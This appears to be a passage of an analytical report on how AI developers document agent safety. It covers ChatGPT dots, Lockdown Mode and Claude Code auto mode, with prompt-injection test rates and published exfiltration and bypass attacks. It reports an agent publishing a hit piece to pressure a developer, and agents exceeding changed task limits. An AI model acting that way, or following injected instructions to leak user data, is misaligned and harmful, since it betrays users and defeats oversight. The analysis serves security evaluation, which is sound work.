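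Features also change too often for developers to write a full report on every change. PromptArmor found that 37% of the connectors it tracked for ChatGPT and Claude changed within about six weeks. A report on each connector would soon be out of date, while the model's card would apply until the developer changed the model.

Developers also worry about helping attackers. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards for dots, a new kind of agent built on Astra, and withheld details it called "potentially useful to attackers". This is a good reason to withhold the text of a successful attack but a weaker reason to withhold a success rate, and OpenAI published many rates for the same product.

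A gradual release can act as a test. For example, OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw before ChatGPT's connectors became generally available, although an outside company had to find it. OpenAI also limited access to plugins in 2023, partly because of its red-teaming results, and it says it will keep testing dots "throughout deployment". But people who join a preview are exposed to its risks before the testing is finished, so they need the documentation at least as much as later users.

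### Staufer's objection

Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, argues that safety-critical behaviour depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and "not just the underlying model". He told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model. He isn't claiming that tests of the model are useless.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. The problem is clearest when one company makes the model and another makes the product. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, but customers configure the agents and choose what triggers them. OpenAI can't anticipate all those uses, and HubSpot's customers have no way to inspect the model. OpenAI has less of an excuse with ChatGPT Agent, because it controls both the model and the software around it.

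Eriksen, an outside expert quoted in Fortune (2025), made a similar point about AI browsers, saying that users delegate authority to systems designed without "strong isolation or a clear permission model". Isolation and permissions are part of the product, so a better AI model would not provide them.

Staufer also told Free Malaysia Today that incidents increasingly show memory and tools combining to produce actions users may not have intended. His example was an agent that published a "hit piece" about the software developer Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh described this as an attempt to make him accept the agent's changes to a shared project. An anonymous person who claimed to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions. The case fits Staufer's argument, but nobody has confirmed that person's account, and it is unclear whether the model, its memory or its instructions caused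 the agent's behavior.

Staufer concedes that testing an agent in the context where people use it is "just very hard to do" and that only the largest AI companies currently do it. That is a serious objection to requiring full reports from every company, but not to requiring them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and structured requirements may be needed.

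### What recent cards measure about tools

Recent system cards test models with tools. OpenAI's Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, reports on a test using conversations in which the model can act through connected plugins. The test measures how safely Astra handles sensitive or harmful requests, but not whether text from a third party can hijack it.

OpenAI tested for hijacking with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. Astra's average resistance to indirect prompt injection was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also reports results from the security company Gray Swan, based on 1,810 attacks in coding, computer use and tool use. Attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results for Astra differ widely because the tests use different attacks and count attempts differently.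 Figures from different publications are also hard to compare. In July, for example, Schneier gave 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Earlier OpenAI cards included a prompt injection test called "Connectors". OpenAI has retired it because recent models pass almost every case. This is reasonable, since such a test can't show which model is safer. But the new results aren't broken down by feature, so a Gmail user can no longer look up a figure for connectors. The card also has no prompt injection results specifically for memory or MCP.

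Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar structure. Its prompt injection section covers tool use, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use, but has no heading for memory, connectors or MCP. The tool-use tests may include email or file tools, which would make them relevant to connectors. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the external prompt injection benchmark.

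Anthropic's results also show that the product affects how a model behaves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests. Developers who use the same models through Anthropic's API without those instructions would get different results.

The Index lists a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but it is unclear whether Google's cards for its 2026 models report tests of memory, connectors or MCP.

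### How much the product changes the result

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces come closest to separating the model from the product. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, messaging, sales and other applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without ChatGPT's default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

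| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy more than halved the overall rate, so a test of the model alone would have poorly predicted how the product behaves. For Astra, most of the improvement came from the model, and the policy added little. The Astra result supports the developers' view, at least for mistakes a model makes under unclear instructions. However, the policy did not reduce Astra's data exfiltration. OpenAI also designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often these outcomes occur in ordinary use.

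### The appendix on dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the Astra card. Dots are always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by text message, email and Slack as well as in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them separately because an agent that works proactively is more likely to encounter new emails and other content from connected apps. OpenAI's reasoning is close to Staufer's argument.

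OpenAI ran one test 100 times, each time sending dots 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. The attacker knew the agent's confirmation policy and the tools it could use, which a stranger might not know. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, the attacker rewrote an email after each failure and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

These results are impressive but leave some risk. If the 100 runs count as independent trials, zero successes is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% per run, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's attacker was also a version of GPT-Red, so Astra may have learned to resist its style of attack in particular.

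Human testers found weaknesses that the email tests missed. Dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures better and ask for confirmation more reliably, so OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some scenarios. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but says attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

OpenAI also gave dots a series of related tasks in the same environment, with limits that often changed without the user saying so. Dots overstepped those limits in 8.6% of cases with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. A test that ends after one task can't detect this problem. OpenAI classed the violations as moderate and found no severe ones. One example is carrying information between unrelated tasks, which could matter to someone who uses the same assistant for medical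 appointments and work.

The appendix meets all four requirements for safety documentation if OpenAI published it by the day users first got dots, which is not established. It also weakens the argument that features change too quickly for cards to cover, since OpenAI added it 26 days after publishing the original card and recorded the addition in a dated change log.

### What a model-level test can and cannot reveal

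A risk that would remain after the developer swapped in a different model probably lies in the product. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork worked with both Claude Haiku and the more capable Opus 4.5. The model had to follow hidden instructions, a weakness that a developer can measure for a system card, but the files got out through a gap in Cowork's list of approved addresses. VentureBeat described the leak as the same vulnerability that Anthropic had measured in its card for Opus 4.6, which accounts for the model's behavior but not the gap in the list.

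| Feature | What a model-level test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | How often the model obeys a hostile email or document | Whether the product lets data out through images, links or approved sites |
| Memory | How often the model saves a planted fact, or becomes more sycophantic when given a profile | What the product stores about a real user, for how long, and how it presents this to the model |
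| MCP servers and apps | Whether the model obeys a poisoned tool description | What the server's operator does with the data, or changes later |
| Scheduled tasks | Whether the model exceeds its limits over a long series of tasks | Whether the task waits for approval, and who can turn approval off |

The division isn't absolute, because developers can test a model inside a realistic copy of the product, as OpenAI did with dots. They can also test memory by giving the model profiles in the form their product creates. Jain and colleagues found that the form affects sycophancy, and a developer who tested the model only without a profile would have missed most of that effect.

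Developers could cover most of the right-hand column without running an attack, by stating which outside addresses the product can contact, which actions skip approval, and where it places saved memories in the model's context. This short document would be easy to update when a feature changed, and the model's card could supply the attack rates. Publishing it would give attackers some help, but PromptArmor and Radware found several of these weaknesses by using the products as customers.

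## 2026: warning labels, Lockdown Mode and published feature tests

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" warning on the screens where people switch on certain riskier features. It also introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. Neither came with test results. In August, Anthropic changed a default setting in Claude Code, its coding agent, and published figures to justify the change.

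### The Elevated Risk label

OpenAI applied the label to "a short list of existing capabilities" in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and its coding assistant, Codex. It did not publish the list and named only one feature, network access in Codex, which lets the assistant look up documentation online. The settings screen for network access shows the label with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Developers can also use that screen to limit Codex to approved sites.

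OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* defines a labelled feature as one with risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". Prompt injection is the most common of these risks. Codex is again the only example. OpenAI uses similar words elsewhere about letting a connected app take all actions without asking, but that doesn't establish that the setting carries the label. It is also unclear whether the Gmail connector, developer mode or event-triggered tasks carry it.

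In a note on the same page, OpenAI offers labelled features "on an optional and early access basis", outside the usual representations and warranties for its generally available services. This makes the missing list a bigger problem, because a business customer would want to know which features lack those promises before an employee switches one on.

Under the four-part test, the label names the feature, because it sits beside the control that turns it on. The accompanying text describes the risk and admits that some of it remains. OpenAI reports no testing, so developers learn that a web page might hijack Codex, but not how often this happens. OpenAI also added the labels to features that people were already using, so they can't count as launch-day documentation.

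OpenAI plans to remove a label when it decides that better safeguards have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use, but it gives no threshold for that decision. If it published one, such as a maximum success rate against a named attacker, users could check each removal against it. A dated list of labels would at least let users see when a warning was removed.

### What Lockdown Mode closes

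OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, whose administrators assign it to particular people. On 4 June 2026 it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The table is based on a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
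|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Cannot connect to the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off; the user's own uploads still work |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections |
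| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of chats | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

When ChatGPT reads a cached page, it opens a copy that OpenAI already holds, so no request reaches the attacker's server. Lockdown Mode would have blocked the main ways data leaked in several earlier attacks. AgentFlayer leaked it through an image address, and ShadowLeak through a web page that deep research opened. The model may still obey a hidden instruction, as OpenAI acknowledges, and so give a wrong answer. Memory also stays on, so a false memory saved under Lockdown Mode could affect a later chat after the user has switched the mode off.

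Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, which is a stranger omission because that is the only feature OpenAI names as carrying elevated risk. A developer who turns on the mode to protect sensitive code has to find and change the Codex setting separately.

For managed workspaces, OpenAI ranks apps by how easily an attacker could use them to extract data. It advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against write actions in a trusted app if the administrator can't tell who will see the result. This advice covers the 2025 GitHub demonstration, in which Claude published private information by proposing a change to a public repository. OpenAI treats reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because it changes nothing but can supply the data an attacker wants. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, users can't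 use Lockdown Mode and developer mode at the same time. This prevents anyone from adding custom MCP servers through developer mode while Lockdown Mode is on.

The help page is better safety documentation than the label. There, OpenAI names the setting, explains which risk it reduces, lists what it does not change and warns that it "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", but gives no test results.

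### What Lockdown Mode implies about the default settings

The day after the June extension, Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model that an attacker could fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do "not provide robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks". OpenAI had nearly said so in February, when it conceded that some network features carry risks nobody in the industry has fully addressed. A week after that announcement, OpenAI patched a flaw that let an injected prompt leak conversation data through domain-name lookups, as TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reported.

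In February, OpenAI wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and described the intended users as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In a tweet that Willison added to his note, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the loss of functions was worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data put them at higher risk.

Willison and OpenAI can both be right. A default that fails against a determined attacker may still be adequate for people such attackers haven't noticed, and confirmed thefts through ChatGPT's connectors remain hard to find. Lockdown Mode also limits ChatGPT heavily, removing live browsing, deep research and most connected apps.

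But OpenAI's argument works best if attackers pick important targets, and an attacker can instead email the same hidden instruction to thousands of people. For most people, the risk probably depends more on which accounts they have connected than on how prominent they are. OpenAI could help them decide whether to use Lockdown Mode by publishing how often the same attacks extract data with it on and off.

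### A leak between two ChatGPT accounts

In June 2026 Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found that data could pass between unrelated ChatGPT accounts. The environments in which ChatGPT ran different users' code could not reach the internet or one another, but they shared an internal software store, where one account could leave messages for another. The report, by Alexey Bukhteyev, is dated 8 September on Check Point Research's *AI Research* page.

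In the demonstration described in CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question while also reading data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing it to the attacker's account. The victim might see nothing unusual in the chat. The attack required the victim to send a message in a shared chat the attacker had prepared, paste in a malicious prompt, or use a custom GPT with hidden instructions. CNews writes that ChatGPT mistakenly let some Gmail users read other people's mail, which makes the access sound accidental.

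By the time Check Point finished its report, the channel no longer worked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal store. The finding matters for documentation because the weakness was outside both the model and the Gmail connector, although connecting Gmail gave an attacker more data to take. A prompt injection test on the connector could have measured how often ChatGPT obeyed the hidden instruction, but it would probably have missed the channel unless the testers also examined the shared store.

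The stolen data also travelled inside OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode mainly to stop requests that leave them. It is unclear whether the mode would have stopped this attack. Blocking live access to Gmail should have protected the mailbox on a personal account, but not necessarily the text of the conversation.

### The Lockdown Mode bypass

Bukhteyev also found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview web pages it writes, and OpenAI isolates the preview from the rest of the application. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI forced to patch after experts bypass ChatGPT 'lockdown mode'*, Check Point found that a pop-up window opened from the preview could escape both the isolation and the mode's restrictions.

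Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, chatting with an attacker's custom GPT was enough to send the user's messages to the attacker. In a browser, the user had to open the preview, according to *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. An attacker could also display a fake login page or a fake ChatGPT update, though the user had to click to download the malware in the update. TechRadar's article does not support its headline's claim of access to the "entire chat history".

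OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September by removing two permissions from the preview, and Check Point confirmed that its bypass no longer worked. Check Point published the finding on 5 November, after the fix. None of these accounts describes an attack on a real user.

Lockdown Mode is a deterministic defence, like the rule that once limited which addresses Claude could open. Both failed because they blocked the routes out that their designers had listed but missed another. Lockdown Mode still closes many routes, so the bypass is a poor reason to leave it off. The bypass also shows why OpenAI is right to warn about "newly discovered techniques" on its help page.

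### Auto mode in Claude Code

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic also scans outside content for injected instructions and warns Claude if it finds any. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

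This removes a human check, which could raise the risk, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that the check was weak. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

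The gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session looks like consent fatigue. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own code. Developers on a live project might take more care, although the 97% approval rate suggests many don't. Auto mode also let through 116 dangerous commands (11%), which Willison pointed out while accepting that it was better than constant approval requests.

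Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

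In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic saw some of the attacks and improved the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% rate covers both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. Anthropic warns that neither rate applies to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

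### What 0 of 720 can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked sensitive data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
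| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Nearly every attempt against the Claude models failed, even without auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test is good evidence of the models' own resistance but shows little about what auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of that review the week before the post, which could change the result.

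As with OpenAI's email test of dots, zero successes do not rule out a real success rate above zero. For 720 independent attempts, the upper limit on that rate is about 0.4% at 95% confidence.

The attempts aren't independent, though, because each scenario ran ten times. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%, so roughly one in 25 scenarios of this kind could be vulnerable without any appearing in the test. For a single scenario, ten failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

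These limits apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs used. It had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so none of the compared models faced an attacker who adapted to its defences. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 how much such adaptation can matter. In a different test, with 15 attempts per scenario, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0%. Trajectory Labs also built its own browser tools for the evaluation, so the results leave out safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, which might have stopped more attacks.

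An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, tweeted that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation first, and suggested that a malicious software package might get past auto mode. On 26 August Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that tricked Claude Code into running code from a downloaded file. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two variants worked in three and four of five. Willison (2026) adds that in a few cases auto mode blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

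As Rehberger acknowledges, his samples are too small to give a reliable rate. They also don't contradict Trajectory Labs' result of 0 of 720, because he designed a new attack that Trajectory Labs hadn't tested. Both results can help a developer decide how much to trust auto mode. Anthropic had written that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and had recommended manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

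The post meets all four requirements for safety documentation, and Anthropic published it a week before the new default took effect. Outsiders could question the result because Anthropic had disclosed the number of scenarios, the model the attacks were tuned on and the safeguards it left out. OpenAI's labels include no comparable information.

### Auto mode beyond coding

On 22 October Anthropic added an update to the top of the post, saying that the following week it would begin making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the figures in the post were "specifically for Claude Code".

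The gap matters because the apps can do different kinds of harm. A command that deletes a production database is obviously dangerous, but an email that sends a contract to the wrong person may look like any other unless the classifier knows who was meant to receive it. Approval prompts were one of the main protections for write actions in connected apps, including during unattended work. An automated check may well do better than a tired user there too, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has published test results for those apps.

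### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google had disclosed a similar risk in November 2025 for Antigravity, its coding tool. Willison reported that Google's page for security researchers listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as "known issues" that it was working to fix and would not pay rewards for reporting. PromptArmor had just shown that a malicious web page could make Antigravity collect login keys and send them out through a site on its default list of approved addresses. Like OpenAI with its label, Google named the feature and admitted the risk, but it put the warning on a page meant for security researchers.

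It is unclear whether Google, Microsoft or Meta offered an equivalent of Lockdown Mode by December 2026, or published attack rates alongside a change to an assistant's default settings. Google DeepMind's attack rates for Gemini 4 Argon don't settle this, because they are for the model without the finished product's protections.
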